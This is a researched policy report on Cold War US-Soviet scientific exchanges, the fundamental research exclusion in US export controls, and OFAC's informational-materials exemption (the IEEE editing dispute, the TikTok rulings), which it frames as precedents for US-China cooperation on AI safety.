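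One reason was a ban on high-level contacts. Senior officials had to head the joint commissions, so the ban kept Washington from appointing a new American co-chairman for the environment agreement. The Environmental Protection Agency then had trouble organizing even routine business. Existing projects in the health programs were due to finish over the next three years, and officials expected no new ones without direction from the White House. Because the work under an agreement can dwindle while the agreement remains in force, a list of agreements in force is a poor measure of contact.

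### What continued

Some joint work continued through the worst years. In 1983, under the environment agreement, Moscow zoos sent three young Siberian tigers to the United States, and scientists from both countries studied pollution over the Pacific from a Soviet research ship. American and Soviet physicists ran long experiments together under the atomic energy agreement. In December 1983, a Soviet satellite carried American equipment for biological research, more than a year after the space agreement had expired.

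The academies also opened a new channel during the suspension. The American academy proposed talks on arms control in June and August 1980, a few months after it stopped the joint symposia. It exempted the talks from the suspension because it considered them so important. An exploratory meeting followed in June 1981, and the two academies' Committees on International Security and Arms Control began holding closed meetings in January 1982, a month after martial law began in Poland. By 2004 the committees had met 30 times.

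These talks were unofficial on the American side only. A secret file in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) shows that the Secretariat of the Communist Party's Central Committee voted on receiving the American delegation in December 1980. Extracts went to Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov. The Soviet scientists' access to people of this rank was part of the channel's value, but it also meant that their leaders could have closed the channel at any time.

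The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West had discussed arms control since 1957, also continued. They met in Warsaw in August 1982, while Poland was still under martial law.

The United States and the Soviet Union also shared knowledge about preventing accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosions. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites this cooperation as a precedent for talks on AI. In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviets know in general terms about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a warhead without authorization. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist and co-author of the paper, argues in a 2024 study of this cooperation that a rival can learn a simple idea like this from a distance, but that complex safeguards involve know-how that specialists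 can pass on only through close collaboration. That kind of collaboration came after the Soviet collapse, when American and Russian specialists worked on the security of Russia's arsenal.

The precedent is therefore encouraging for sharing general safety ideas, which nobody can take back once an official has described them in public. It is less encouraging for work that requires visits, such as one country's specialists learning to run the other's safety tests. Those visits would need visas, funds and official approval, which the governments withheld in the 1980s.

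### Recovery from 1985

The National Academy had suspended its meetings with the Soviet academy partly in the hope of protecting Sakharov, but it restarted broad cooperation in 1985, while he was still in exile. By then its contacts with the Soviet academy had shrunk so much that its leaders saw no realistic prospect of influencing human rights cases. Unlike the German research organizations that froze cooperation with Russia in 2022, the National Academy had said what changes it wanted, but it ended the suspension without getting them. Sakharov returned to Moscow in December 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to relax Soviet policy.

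The governments followed at the Geneva summit of November 1985, where Reagan and Gorbachev signed a new general exchange agreement. According to instructions held by the Reagan Library, American negotiators had been ready to leave without one if the Soviets did not offer enough in return. In January 1988 the academies replaced a two-year agreement with a five-year one, which gave either side fewer chances to let the program lapse. The Scientist's *U.S. Academy Encouraged By New Pact With Soviets* linked the new agreement to Gorbachev's reforms.

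In 1980 some scientists argued for keeping the framework of exchange so that governments could turn the system "back on as readily as possible" (Physics Today, 1980). Cooperation from the later 1980s onward partly supports their argument. American and Soviet scientists studied the ozone hole together, and in August 1991 a Soviet weather satellite carried a NASA instrument into orbit. Doel reports that many American participants call the 1980s the golden age of joint work, and gives much of the credit to habits and friendships formed before 1980. The participants' memories are hard to reconcile with the figures for 1982, and probably reflect the second half of the decade and the experience of those whose projects survived.

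### Did quiet, useful contact last?

Governments may have used visible contact to send signals and left quiet, mutually useful contact alone. Much of the record fits this explanation. The academy canceled conferences but not private visits, and its closed talks on arms control began in the middle of a crisis. The agreement for the space program, which had produced the televised docking of American and Soviet spacecraft in 1975, ended in 1982.

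But being useful did little to protect an agreement. The State Department considered the space agreement one of the few under which the United States clearly gained more than it gave, but the United States government let it lapse. The oceans agreement was useful and low-profile. In 1982 it put 13 American scientists on a Soviet ship, saving an American agency about $1.25 million, yet participation that year was 5% of the 1979 level. In 1983 the agreement supported only a few routine visitors.

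The visibility of the agreements seems to explain which ones Washington ended, but not why activity collapsed under some that it kept. Work under the surviving agreements depended on government funds and on senior officials being allowed to meet, which explains more of the collapse. The arms control talks had neither problem, because the academies raised money for them and no minister had to attend.

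The record is also mixed on whether governments cut science first because they lose little by it. When President Carter cut scientific exchange in 1980, he also imposed a grain embargo that hurt American farmers. Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981, but scientific exchange stayed far below its old level. After martial law was declared in Poland, he did not reimpose the embargo, but he suspended licensed exports to the Soviet Union, including gas pipeline technology, at some cost to American companies. In both crises, the United States restricted science and trade together, but the grain trade recovered before scientific exchange did.

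### The critics' case

Critics of the exchanges, including the Heritage Foundation, thought the Soviets benefited more than the Americans did. They said Moscow sent some ballet troupes but mainly sent scientists to study American research. Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote in 1982 that Soviet visitors were "often directly involved in applied military research". The concern had some basis, since the Corson panel, which wrote the 1982 academy report, found that Moscow had sometimes given exchange visitors information-gathering assignments and that visitors had strayed beyond their agreed fields of study.

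Defenders replied that such leaks were a small part of the problem. The Corson panel found a substantial transfer of American technology to the Soviet Union, much of it with military uses, but attributed an insignificant share to universities and open scientific communication. More than 25 evaluations of the cooperative programs in the 1970s and early 1980s generally found that little sensitive technology had leaked through them. The academies had an interest in that conclusion because they ran one of the programs, but the State Department gave Congress a similar assessment of the government agreements. Intelligence agencies screened the projects and rarely found a risk. When they did, officials canceled or changed the project.

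The exchanges leaked little, mainly because they avoided militarily important fields. Supporters of similar exchanges on AI safety can't rely on this defense, since both countries' armed forces want reliable AI systems. Even in the 1980s the separation was imperfect, and both Soviets and Americans found military uses for what they learned. An American participant in a joint project on polymer concrete used what he learned there to win a contract for building MX missile bases.

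## The fundamental research exclusion in US export controls

The fundamental research exclusion covers the new, unpublished results that the 1980 export rules did not exempt. Researchers who qualify can share these results with a Chinese colleague without an export license.

### From the leakage alarm to NSDD-189

The conference disputes of the early 1980s were part of a longer argument. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 comment in Physics Today, dates that argument to the Bucy report of 1976, a study for the Pentagon's Defense Science Board. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored the Corson panel, which produced the National Academies' report *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Its chairman, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, discussed the findings with Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger.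 According to the press report *Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks*, Corson said afterwards that Weinberger was "torn between his impulses" toward openness and what his staff were telling him about leaks from universities.

The panel did see one danger on campus, which was that visitors who work on a project for months can pick up know-how that no paper contains. But the panel thought export controls were a poor remedy, because scientists could not tell what the controls covered. The government's list of militarily critical technologies, a reference for export control officials, ran to about 700 pages, and part of it was secret, so some exporters could not consult it.

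The panel wanted to leave most university research free of any restriction and to classify the small part that would soon lead to military products. In between it saw a narrow gray area, where limits short of secrecy made sense. A field belonged there only if it met all four of these conditions:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon turns into applications.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civil and military uses and involves production techniques.
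- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

In such a field, the government could bar citizens of designated countries from projects it paid for. It would also have 60 days to seek changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel wanted to set these limits through written agreements rather than through export controls. For research in general, it preferred "security by accomplishment", meaning staying ahead of the Soviets by doing better science.

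In February 1983 the White House ordered a study of technology transfer policy, and on September 21, 1985, President Reagan issued NSDD-189.

### What the directive protects

The directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), requires an agency to decide before it awards a grant or contract whether the research needs classification. If so, the usual secrecy rules apply. Otherwise, the agency may not restrict how scientists conduct or report the work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The main benefit for scientists is that they learn early whether their work will be classified. Universities could turn down classified work when offered it, and most did, but scientists cannot plan for an order that arrives five days before a meeting.

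The exception for statutes is large because Congress authorizes export controls by statute, so the Commerce Department could apply them to unclassified research without breaching the directive. The directive also covers only federally funded research, so a professor funded by a company or a foundation depends entirely on the separate exemption in the export rules.

Later administrations kept the directive. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, reaffirmed it in November 2001. Military agencies nevertheless added restrictions to unclassified research after the September 11 attacks, and in June 2008 a senior Pentagon official, John Young, told them to stop, according to FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. Less than two years later another official, Ashton Carter, told them again, according to Aftergood (2010) in *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*.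 Carter's memorandum was looser than the directive because it allowed restrictions under "applicable federal statutes, regulations, or executive orders", and agencies write their own regulations.

Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes the directive as still current in March 2026. The exclusion is a separate rule, so it would survive if a president replaced the directive, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could narrow the exclusion while the directive remained in force.

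### How the present rule works

The exclusion is in BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It applies to software and to "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, make or use a product. It does not cover equipment, materials or samples. Much basic science, such as a theorem about prime numbers, needs no exclusion because it is not "technology" in this sense.

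Published information, the simplest case, includes anything the public can get without limits on passing it on, through journals, libraries, websites or conferences open to the interested public. A draft also counts as published if its author sends it to co-authors, editors, reviewers or the organizers of an open conference and intends it to become public if accepted. The co-authors and editors can be abroad. Under this wording, the organizers of the 1980 bubble memory meeting would have needed no license for its talks. The exclusion has exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files that a machine can use directly to make gun parts.

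Unpublished results qualify for the exclusion only if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so, so the university has to look at the terms of the research. Research meant for publication qualifies "whether it is ever accepted by scientific journals or not", according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

Some kinds of review before publication do no harm:

- A sponsor or university may check whether publication would endanger a patent, if this delays the paper only temporarily.
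- A sponsor may check that the paper does not give away confidential information that the sponsor supplied.
- A federal agency or federally funded laboratory may review papers by its own scientists under its usual procedures.

Research loses the exclusion if its sponsor can refuse publication, or if a government condition keeps foreigners out of the project or lets officials block the paper. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that any citizenship-based limit on who may join the research team has the same effect. A contract can remind researchers that export laws exist without affecting the exclusion.

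Results can lose or regain the exclusion during a project. If the researchers or their employer decide to keep a finding secret, it becomes subject to the EAR. If a sponsor later drops its restrictions, the results qualify again.

The exclusion does not cover what researchers bring into a project. If a company gives a laboratory its unpublished chip designs, those designs remain controlled even if the exclusion covers everything the laboratory does with them. The University of Hawaii describes this as the difference between "input data" and "output data". The exclusion also does not protect researchers from Treasury sanctions. An American who advises a sanctioned laboratory in Iran may be violating them even if all the advice will be published in a journal.

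Information that loses the exclusion becomes subject to the EAR, but sharing it is not automatically illegal. The university must then work out, usually before the research can go on, whether that particular technology needs a license for that country and recipient. Often it does not, but the university has to classify the technology properly to find out, rather than rely on a professor's guess.

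### One project under three sets of terms

Suppose a professor in Ohio is looking for a better way to grow crystals for high-speed chips. The professor hires a doctoral student who is a Chinese citizen without a green card.

A foundation pays for the work without imposing restrictions and lets the professor decide what to publish. The student can see everything the project produces, including failed runs, raw data and source code, and can discuss it with a former teacher in Beijing. None of this is subject to the EAR, even though most of it will never appear in the final paper.

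**A sponsor's right to approve publication.** Now suppose a chip company funds the same experiments under a contract that lets it block publication. The results no longer count as meant for publication. If they include technology that needs a license for export to China, showing the student the laboratory notebook or explaining its contents is a deemed export to China, and the university would need a license first. It might do better to renegotiate the contract so that the company may check drafts only for its own confidential information and for inventions to patent, which would restore the exclusion.

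**A controlled instrument.** The company has agreed to unrestricted publication, but the laboratory uses a crystal-growth reactor that is on the control list. The results are still free of export controls. The student may also run the reactor, since a deemed export happens only if inspecting a machine or talking about it reveals controlled technology or source code. The exclusion doesn't cover the manufacturer's unpublished design drawings, because the professor did not produce them in the project, so the student may need a license to see them. Sending the reactor to a colleague in China would be an ordinary export of goods.

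The contract mattered more than the student or the science. A university that wants to employ foreign students freely must therefore read its contracts closely, and has reason to refuse money from sponsors who want control over publication.

### The arms rules and the Roth case

The State Department regulates weapons and military technology separately, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). ITAR also exempts fundamental research, but more narrowly. The work must take place at an accredited institution of higher learning in the United States. According to Oklahoma State University, research loses the exemption if the university or its researchers accept other restrictions on publication, or if the government funds it and specific controls on access to the results apply.

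The EAR does not limit the exclusion to universities or to work in the United States, so a company laboratory that publishes its research can use it. Yet universities often apply the stricter conditions to all research. The University of Hawaii requires an accredited American institution under both sets of rules, and the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* states that the exclusion does not cover research abroad. This is easier for an export control office to administer, but it can deter researchers from work that the EAR does not restrict.

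J. Reece Roth, a plasma specialist at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for ignoring the limits. In the mid-2000s he worked on an Air Force project, run through a small Knoxville company, to steer drones with plasma devices on their wings. Arms export controls applied to the technical data. Roth gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to them and took project material on a lecture trip to China, although the university's export control officer had warned him. A jury convicted him in 2008, a judge sentenced him to four years, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011. The court held that prosecutors had to show Roth knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew the data were on the government's list of military items.

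Roth's project was not fundamental research, even though his graduate students were doing ordinary laboratory work and he had published widely on plasma physics. NSDD-189 distinguishes fundamental research from development and design, and the Air Force was paying for a part of a drone. The case is a poor guide to ordinary academic work because Roth carried military data abroad after being warned, which few professors do.

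### Pressure in 2025 and 2026

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is the exclusion's most persistent critic. Taylor (2023) reported in *CCP Committee Proposes Research Security and Tech Development Initiatives* that by December 2023 the committee wanted to ban American research with Chinese organizations involved in military research and to require researchers to get licenses for some controlled items used in joint projects.

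Staff of the House Select Committee on the CCP searched the scientific literature for papers that acknowledged military funding and had Chinese co-authors. The committee's *CCP on the Quad* (2024) counted more than 8,800, over 2,000 of them with authors from China's defense research and industrial base. Its September 2025 sequel, *Fox in the Henhouse*, found about 1,400 from the previous two years, just over half of which involved that defense base. In December 2025 the committee published a similar report on the Energy Department. That report described thousands of nuclear-related projects and papers, according to FDD's *Congressional Investigation Reveals Federal Research Funding Underwrote China’s Expanding Nuclear Program* (2025).

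Congress considered several bills, and the most intrusive proposal was an amendment to the annual defense act for fiscal 2026. It would have required universities doing Pentagon-funded research related to items under the EAR to identify the researchers involved, track them after they left, and tell the Commerce Department if they went on to work with designated foreign organizations. The researchers would also have had to report on themselves, so a postdoctoral researcher who spent a year on such a project could have had to file reports after moving to another job. Congress left the amendment out of the final act.

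On January 7, 2026, without waiting for a new statute, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued a memorandum banning fundamental research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies. The memorandum also created a shared store of risk reviews and called for more spot checks and, where practicable, automated vetting of researchers, according to the department's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. Later that year, the department ordered 30 American institutions to audit their foreign partnerships by August 31 and assess whether these exposed export-controlled research. Institutions that refused could lose eligibility for federal research money.

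None of this altered the exclusion. The text in force on August 17, 2026, is still the one BIS published in June 2016. BIS has amended the companion rule on published information, most recently in April 2024, but the recent changes concerned files for making guns. However, researchers who use the exclusion may now have to disclose their ties to listed universities and may lose a grant over them.

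### The argument over narrowing it

The best argument in *From Ph.D. to PLA*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, is that the exclusion exempts much more than the published paper. A Chinese partner sees raw data, failed experiments and laboratory methods months before anyone else, and can ask questions about them. The committee writes that "legality is not the same as sound strategic judgment". The Corson panel had the same worry about know-how in 1982.

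One of the committee's examples is a Duke University laboratory that built a prototype "invisibility cloak" against microwaves in 2006. A Chinese doctoral student, Ruopeng Liu, allegedly passed the lab's research to a laboratory in China, and Duke lost the chance to publish some of its own findings first. If Duke meant to publish those findings, the exclusion probably covered them even before publication, so export law would have been little help in preventing such a transfer.

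The committee's counts are weaker evidence. They don't show how closely coauthors worked together or what either side learned, and an author may have joined a defense university after doing the research. The committee rightly complains that nobody has studied whether Americans gain as much from these partnerships as the Chinese do. Without such a study, however, its own claim of a net loss is also unproven. The experience of scientists cut off from foreign research after 1914 suggests that breaking off contact can cause serious losses.

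Defenders of the exclusion also argue that restricting collaboration is pointless because the results will be published anyway, but this does not answer the point about know-how. A better defense is that controls would do a lot of harm and protect little. The Corson panel noted that a determined rival has many other ways to get information, and that universities cannot monitor who learns what. The panel's fourth condition is also hard to meet today, because Chinese laboratories work at the frontier of many of the fields in question and the United States is therefore seldom the only source.

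The two sides disagree most about whether officials can identify dangerous fields in advance. The Corson panel thought they could, and wanted a short list of them. The committee thinks a list of critical technologies will always miss something, because China puts civilian research from many fields to military use. It would rather restrict whom researchers work with than what they study, which helps explain why it has concentrated on grants.

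BIS could do the same through the export rules by withholding the exclusion from work with organizations on the Entity List. Most entries on that list require a license for everything subject to the EAR, however harmless. A privately funded American researcher would then need a license to send raw data to a co-author at Beihang University in Beijing, which has been on the list since 2001. Willfully sending the data without a license could lead to prison. The researcher could still send the draft of their joint paper without one, because the separate rule on published information covers it.

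## The informational-materials exemption and the dispute over editing Iranian papers

An American journal that publishes a paper from Tehran can comply with export controls and still risk violating sanctions, because OFAC may treat the journal's help with the text as a service to Iran. The Berman Amendment, IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, limits OFAC's power to do this. Between 2001 and 2004, American publishers and OFAC argued over how far that limit goes, and whether correcting an Iranian engineer's grammar counts as trade in information or as a service.

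### What Congress took away from presidents

IEEPA has protected personal communication since 1977, but at first it did not protect publications. When an embargo kept out foreign books, the government called this a side effect of a commercial measure, and courts usually agreed. According to the federal district court for eastern Pennsylvania (*Marland v. Trump*, 2020), Congress changed the law in 1988 because the government had seized shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries. Congress also objected to the Treasury's rules on paying for Cuban publications. Under those rules, an American could import a Cuban poster but had to pay into a blocked US account that the seller could not access.

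Howard Berman, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote the amendment to stop both practices. It bars presidents from regulating the import or export of informational materials "directly or indirectly", and "indirectly" covers tricks like the blocked account. Congress applied the same limit to the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, the basis of the Cuba embargo.

In 1994 Congress widened the exemption to cover information "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and added CD-ROMs to the list of examples. According to the conference report, Congress wanted to protect activities "incident to the flow of information", whatever its type. Congress kept the exception for exports that the government controls for national security, or to prevent terrorism or the spread of weapons.

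OFAC's regulations further limit the exemption to works "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and exclude their "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement". Neither phrase is in the statute. The rationale is that buying a finished book is trade in information, while paying for an unwritten book, or helping to write it, is trade in services. This distinction makes some sense for consultants, who could otherwise sell any advice to Iran by writing it down first. It suits science badly because scientists spend much of their time improving one another's unfinished work.

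### From a bank payment to a ruling on grammar

The dispute began in the summer of 2001, when a bank flagged a payment to Iran by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional society with about 360,000 members worldwide and nearly 100 journals. The payment was for a conference venue in Tehran, according to Physics Today's *US Government Backs Off From Imposing Restrictions on Publishers* (2004). IEEE asked OFAC what the sanctions allowed and decided to comply with them while it waited for an answer.

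The IEEE kept sending Iranian manuscripts to referees but stopped editing them. In one year it published about 30 papers from Iran exactly as submitted. It also withdrew most benefits from its members in Iran, Cuba, Libya and Sudan, including IEEE e-mail addresses, online access to its database and conference discounts. Most of the roughly 1,800 members in Iran gave up their memberships.

OFAC replied on September 30, 2003. Peter Suber, an American advocate of open access to research, obtained a copy of the reply and published its central passage (Suber 2003). OFAC wrote that reordering sentences or correcting "syntax, grammar" could produce "a substantively altered or enhanced product", so American editors needed a license to make such changes. IEEE could still print camera-ready papers, which need no further work before printing. In theory, an editor who corrected an Iranian author's grammar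 without a license risked up to ten years in prison.

Other publishers interpreted the same statute differently. The American Institute of Physics and the American Association for the Advancement of Science refused to comply with OFAC's rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Free Press Ruling* (2004). Another publisher had held back but resumed editing because the damage to its publishing program now seemed worse than the risk of prosecution, according to a press report republished in PEN America's *U.S. Embargo Extended to Editing Articles*. More than 5,000 IEEE members signed a petition against their society's policy. IEEE had more to lose than a small journal, but its members in Iran lost services for over two years partly because IEEE asked for permission and waited for it.

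In February 2004 IEEE brought publishers and OFAC together in Washington for their first in-person talks on the question. On March 3 Rep. Berman, who wrote the exemption, called the ruling "patently absurd" in *Letter from Rep. Berman to Richard Newcomb, Director of OFAC* (Berman 2004). He argued that the exemption covered editing and peer review because they were incidental to publication. He pointed out that publishers would otherwise have to print foreign manuscripts unedited or reject them, however good they were. The ruling had also held up a book of poems by Iranian dissidents, whom American policy was supposed to help.

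OFAC relented a month later, at least for IEEE. In a letter dated April 2, 2004, it accepted that the society's peer review was exempt, as were eight kinds of copy editing, from correcting grammar to adding page numbers. But it maintained that Americans would be providing a prohibited service if they worked with an author in a sanctioned country in a way that led to "co-authorship or the equivalent thereof".

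IEEE resumed normal editing immediately but kept most of its restrictions on members. Two publishers' associations and the writers' organization PEN objected that OFAC had approved one society's procedures while still claiming the power to license editing in general (PEN America, *First Amendment problems remain in wake of latest OFAC pronouncement*, 2004). Peter Givler, who led the university presses' association, found it odd that the policy restricted what Americans could learn from Iranians but not what people in Iran could learn about the United States (American Historical Association, 2004).

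OFAC changed its reading again in a letter of July 19, 2004. A newspaper had asked whether it could edit opinion pieces from sanctioned countries to make them more cohesive, argumentative or effective, as it would for its own writers. OFAC replied that this was also exempt if the changes helped readers understand the piece and met the newspaper's standards. In less than ten months, without any change to the regulation, OFAC had gone from treating a corrected sentence as a possible "substantive alteration" to allowing edits that strengthened an author's argument.

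The publishers' groups and PEN sued OFAC that fall. In December 2004 OFAC issued a rule, *Cuban Assets Control Regulations, Sudanese Sanctions Regulations, Iranian Transactions Regulations*, that created general licenses for publishing with Cuba, Sudan and Iran. It again gave no notice and took no public comment, because it considered the rule a foreign affairs function. The licenses allowed nearly everything the publishers wanted to do, including substantive editing and co-writing. But the rule described these activities as ones that "otherwise entail the prohibited exportation of services", so OFAC still claimed the authority to prohibit them. The publishers had argued that Congress barred the president from regulating this work, but they received only a permission that OFAC can revoke at any time.

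### Three acts and one distinction

The disputed distinction is easiest to judge when applied to things a scientist might actually do.

| Act | OFAC's view in September 2003 | OFAC's view in April 2004 | Position since December 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing a camera-ready paper from Tehran | Allowed | Exempt | Exempt under the statute |
| Sending referees' comments to the author | Allowed if the referees do not improve the paper themselves | Exempt if the author decides what to change | Exempt, with a general license for substantive editing |
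| Writing a paper with a colleague in Tehran | Specific license needed | Specific license needed | Allowed under the general license |

The camera-ready paper exists before the journal does anything, so it passes OFAC's test easily.

Peer review is harder to fit within the exemption. A referee may tell the author that an equation is wrong, that the conclusion needs more data or that a section should go, which usually improves the paper. In April 2004, OFAC decided that a referee may point out a problem but not supply new text, and that the author must choose whether and how to fix it. Marc Brodsky, the director of the American Institute of Physics, told Physics Today that he "would like to think that publishers do enhance what they receive". This distinction between commenting and rewriting also becomes arbitrary when a referee has a lot to say, since two scientists who exchange enough detailed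 comments have more or less written the paper together.

Co-writing fails the test completely because no paper exists when the work begins. On OFAC's reading, the statute lets either author send the finished paper to the other's country, but OFAC can still regulate the collaboration that produced it.

### The publishing license today

The Iranian license, *Authorized transactions necessary and ordinarily incident to publishing* (31 CFR 560.538), lets Americans commission and pay in advance for a work that does not yet exist, collaborate on it, edit its substance, add translations or photographs, pay royalties and market it. It covers manuscripts, books, journals and newspapers, in paper or electronic form.

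The license does not apply if a party to the transaction is the government of Iran or is acting on its behalf. OFAC does not count academic and research institutions or their staff as the government for this purpose, because many of Iran's leading universities are public and the exclusion would otherwise cover most Iranian science. A professor at the University of Tehran can therefore write a paper with an American under the license, but the license does not cover an official of Iran's oil ministry who writes for the ministry.

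In 2016 OFAC issued guidance on publishing that covered officials' writing in more detail. According to Sanction Law's *OFAC Issues Guidance on Publishing Activities*, which applied the guidance to opinion pieces by Iran's foreign minister, finished articles are exempt even if an official of a sanctioned government wrote them. A newspaper could print such a piece unchanged, but to rework it under the license, the newspaper would have to decide whether the minister was writing for the government or in a personal capacity. In the Export Law Blog's view, it should have been obvious all along that the exclusion did not cover officials' personal writing.

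The same guidance, issued in 2016, may have tightened the rules on editing. After its more permissive letters of 2004, OFAC had removed three restrictive 2003 rulings from its public index. The 2016 document listed some permitted copy-editing tasks but not the forbidden ones, and TURBOFAC, a research service for sanctions lawyers, thinks the guidance overruled one of the 2004 letters and returned to something like the 2003 position. This makes little difference to a journal with an Iranian author, because the general license permits substantive editing anyway. It matters more where no publishing license applies. The 2004 licenses cover particular countries, so an author at a sanctioned organization elsewhere needs the statutory exemption or some other permission. The AI conference NeurIPS faced this problem in 2026 with submissions from listed Chinese organizations.

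The University of Pennsylvania's *Iran Sanctions* warns staff that the license also does not cover active research leading up to a manuscript, which probably needs a specific license. An American and an Iranian may write up existing results together, but they may not run another experiment together without asking OFAC. After OFAC suspended its general licenses for academic exchange with Iran in August 2026, the university still listed the publishing license as available. It also warns that federal research sponsors may treat co-authorship with someone in Iran as a risk that the researcher must reduce before receiving an award.

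### Reading the paper aloud in Tehran

One IEEPA exemption lets an American send a published paper to Iran, and another covers ordinary travel transactions. OFAC has mostly taken the position that the two together do not allow the author to fly to Tehran and present the paper.

In a 2016 case, a university asked OFAC to confirm that its faculty could give standard academic talks on civil engineering in Iran, using only published material. According to TURBOFAC, OFAC replied that they would need a specific license to attend the conference and present the papers. On this view, a published paper is information, but presenting it is a service to the audience even if the speaker adds nothing to the text. The University of South Florida's *Sanctions & Embargoes* applies the same rule to an online talk if anyone in the live audience is in Iran.

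For some years, the practical effect was more a delay than a ban. OFAC granted similar licenses to the University of Arizona, which had applied in October 2014, and the University of Colorado Denver, which had applied in December 2017. The agency seems to have been willing to approve academic visits of this kind when asked.

OFAC softened its theory in 2024, in a dispute over a conference called the Beirut Exchange, whose organizer wanted to invite speakers who were personally under US sanctions. Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024) reports that OFAC first refused a license on the grounds that giving the speakers an audience was itself a service. OFAC later conceded that the organizer needed no license on the facts of the case, including that nobody planned to give or receive specialized training or assistance.

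That concession helps people who hold policy discussions with sanctioned individuals, but a scientist invited to Tehran can't safely rely on it. The Iran program bans services to the whole country, and a technical lecture is much closer to specialized training than to a political discussion. Pennsylvania still tells its staff to consult the university before joining a conference in Iran, even remotely. Since September 10, 2026, OFAC has also presumed it will deny specific licenses involving Iran, so the route Arizona and Colorado used is now mostly closed.

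### How the exemption stopped a president

The IEEE dispute never produced a court ruling on how strongly the statute binds the executive branch. The best test came from a 2020 dispute over TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. On August 6, President Trump used IEEPA to order restrictions on the app. The Commerce Department then prohibited Americans from distributing it through app stores, hosting it, carrying its traffic or using its code in other software. Together, these measures would have shut down TikTok in the United States, where more than 100 million people used it.

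TikTok sued on September 18. Nine days later Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app-store ban, hours before it was due to take effect. On October 30, in a case brought by three people who made their living from TikTok videos, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania blocked all the restrictions. Nichols did the same on December 7. Both judges found that the government had probably exceeded its powers under IEEPA, because the videos were informational materials and the restrictions regulated them at least indirectly.

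The government had argued that it was regulating only transactions between businesses. Each judge rejected this for a different reason, and the difference matters for scientific exchange. For Beetlestone, it was enough that the restrictions would have the effect of stopping users from sending or receiving videos through the app. Nichols considered the purpose of the restrictions in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), decided in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. He reasoned that a regulation controls something indirectly only if the government is aiming at it, and the government had stated in its own documents that it wanted to stop data from reaching China and Chinese propaganda from reaching Americans. He suggested that closing the New York Times for smuggling drugs might be lawful under IEEPA, but closing it to stop the flow of news would not be, even if the government did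 so by forbidding anyone to sell it ink.

Suppose a president prohibited all payments to Chinese universities, and American journals could no longer handle fees from authors there. Under Beetlestone's approach, a publisher could challenge the order by showing that it seriously disrupted the exchange of papers. Under Nichols's approach, the government might win if it mentioned only money in its documents. Nichols drew on *Walsh v. Brady*, a 1991 appeals court decision that let the government keep a businessman from traveling to Cuba to buy political posters because the travel ban was meant to deprive Cuba of hard currency. A broad embargo with a plausible economic purpose could therefore considerably harm science before the exemption applied.

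These were preliminary rulings by trial judges. Jeydel and Egan (2021), lawyers at the firm Steptoe, called the litigation one of the government's most significant setbacks in using IEEPA for national security in *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications*. President Biden revoked the TikTok order in June 2021, before an appeals court had decided the question. Still, within weeks, two judges had stopped a president from using emergency powers against a Chinese company during a period of open hostility. None of the other exemptions discussed so far has such a record, though few scientists could sue as quickly as TikTok did or spend as much on a lawsuit.

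This limit does not apply to Congress, which in April 2024 passed a law barring American app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

### Services, technology and data

Nichols also wrote that the Treasury's "fully created" regulation went beyond the plain meaning of the statute. But a federal appeals court had already approved the regulation in 2011, in a case with much less sympathetic facts.

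Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer with American and Iranian citizenship, sold planning software called ChemPlan. It combined a database with a tool that let users change the inputs and calculate whether a project would be profitable. According to Judge Scirica's opinion in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), Amirnazmi licensed ChemPlan to Iran's state petrochemical company for $64,000 in 1997, traveled there to demonstrate it, and later agreed to provide technology for several chemical plants. A jury convicted him on ten charges, including sanctions violations, false statements and bank fraud, and he received a four-year sentence.

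Amirnazmi argued that the software, ChemPlan, was informational material. The appeals court disagreed and accepted OFAC's distinction, which it read as separating mass-produced works from material made for a particular customer. The court thought this a sensible way to let information circulate without allowing Americans to give a hostile government practical help. The distinction fit ChemPlan slightly awkwardly because large American companies also bought it, but Amirnazmi had offered to tailor it to Iran's needs. By the same logic, a published study of how AI models fail would be well protected, while an evaluation that an American team prepared for one laboratory in a sanctioned country would look like a service.

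The exemption also does not cover information that needs a license under the export rules, as OFAC warned in its 2004 letter to IEEE. The publishing license has the same limit. It does not authorize software development, work on controlled technology, or exports that an American has reason to know will contribute to certain weapons. Published papers are mostly safe because the export rules do not cover published information, but unpublished code and technical data may not be.

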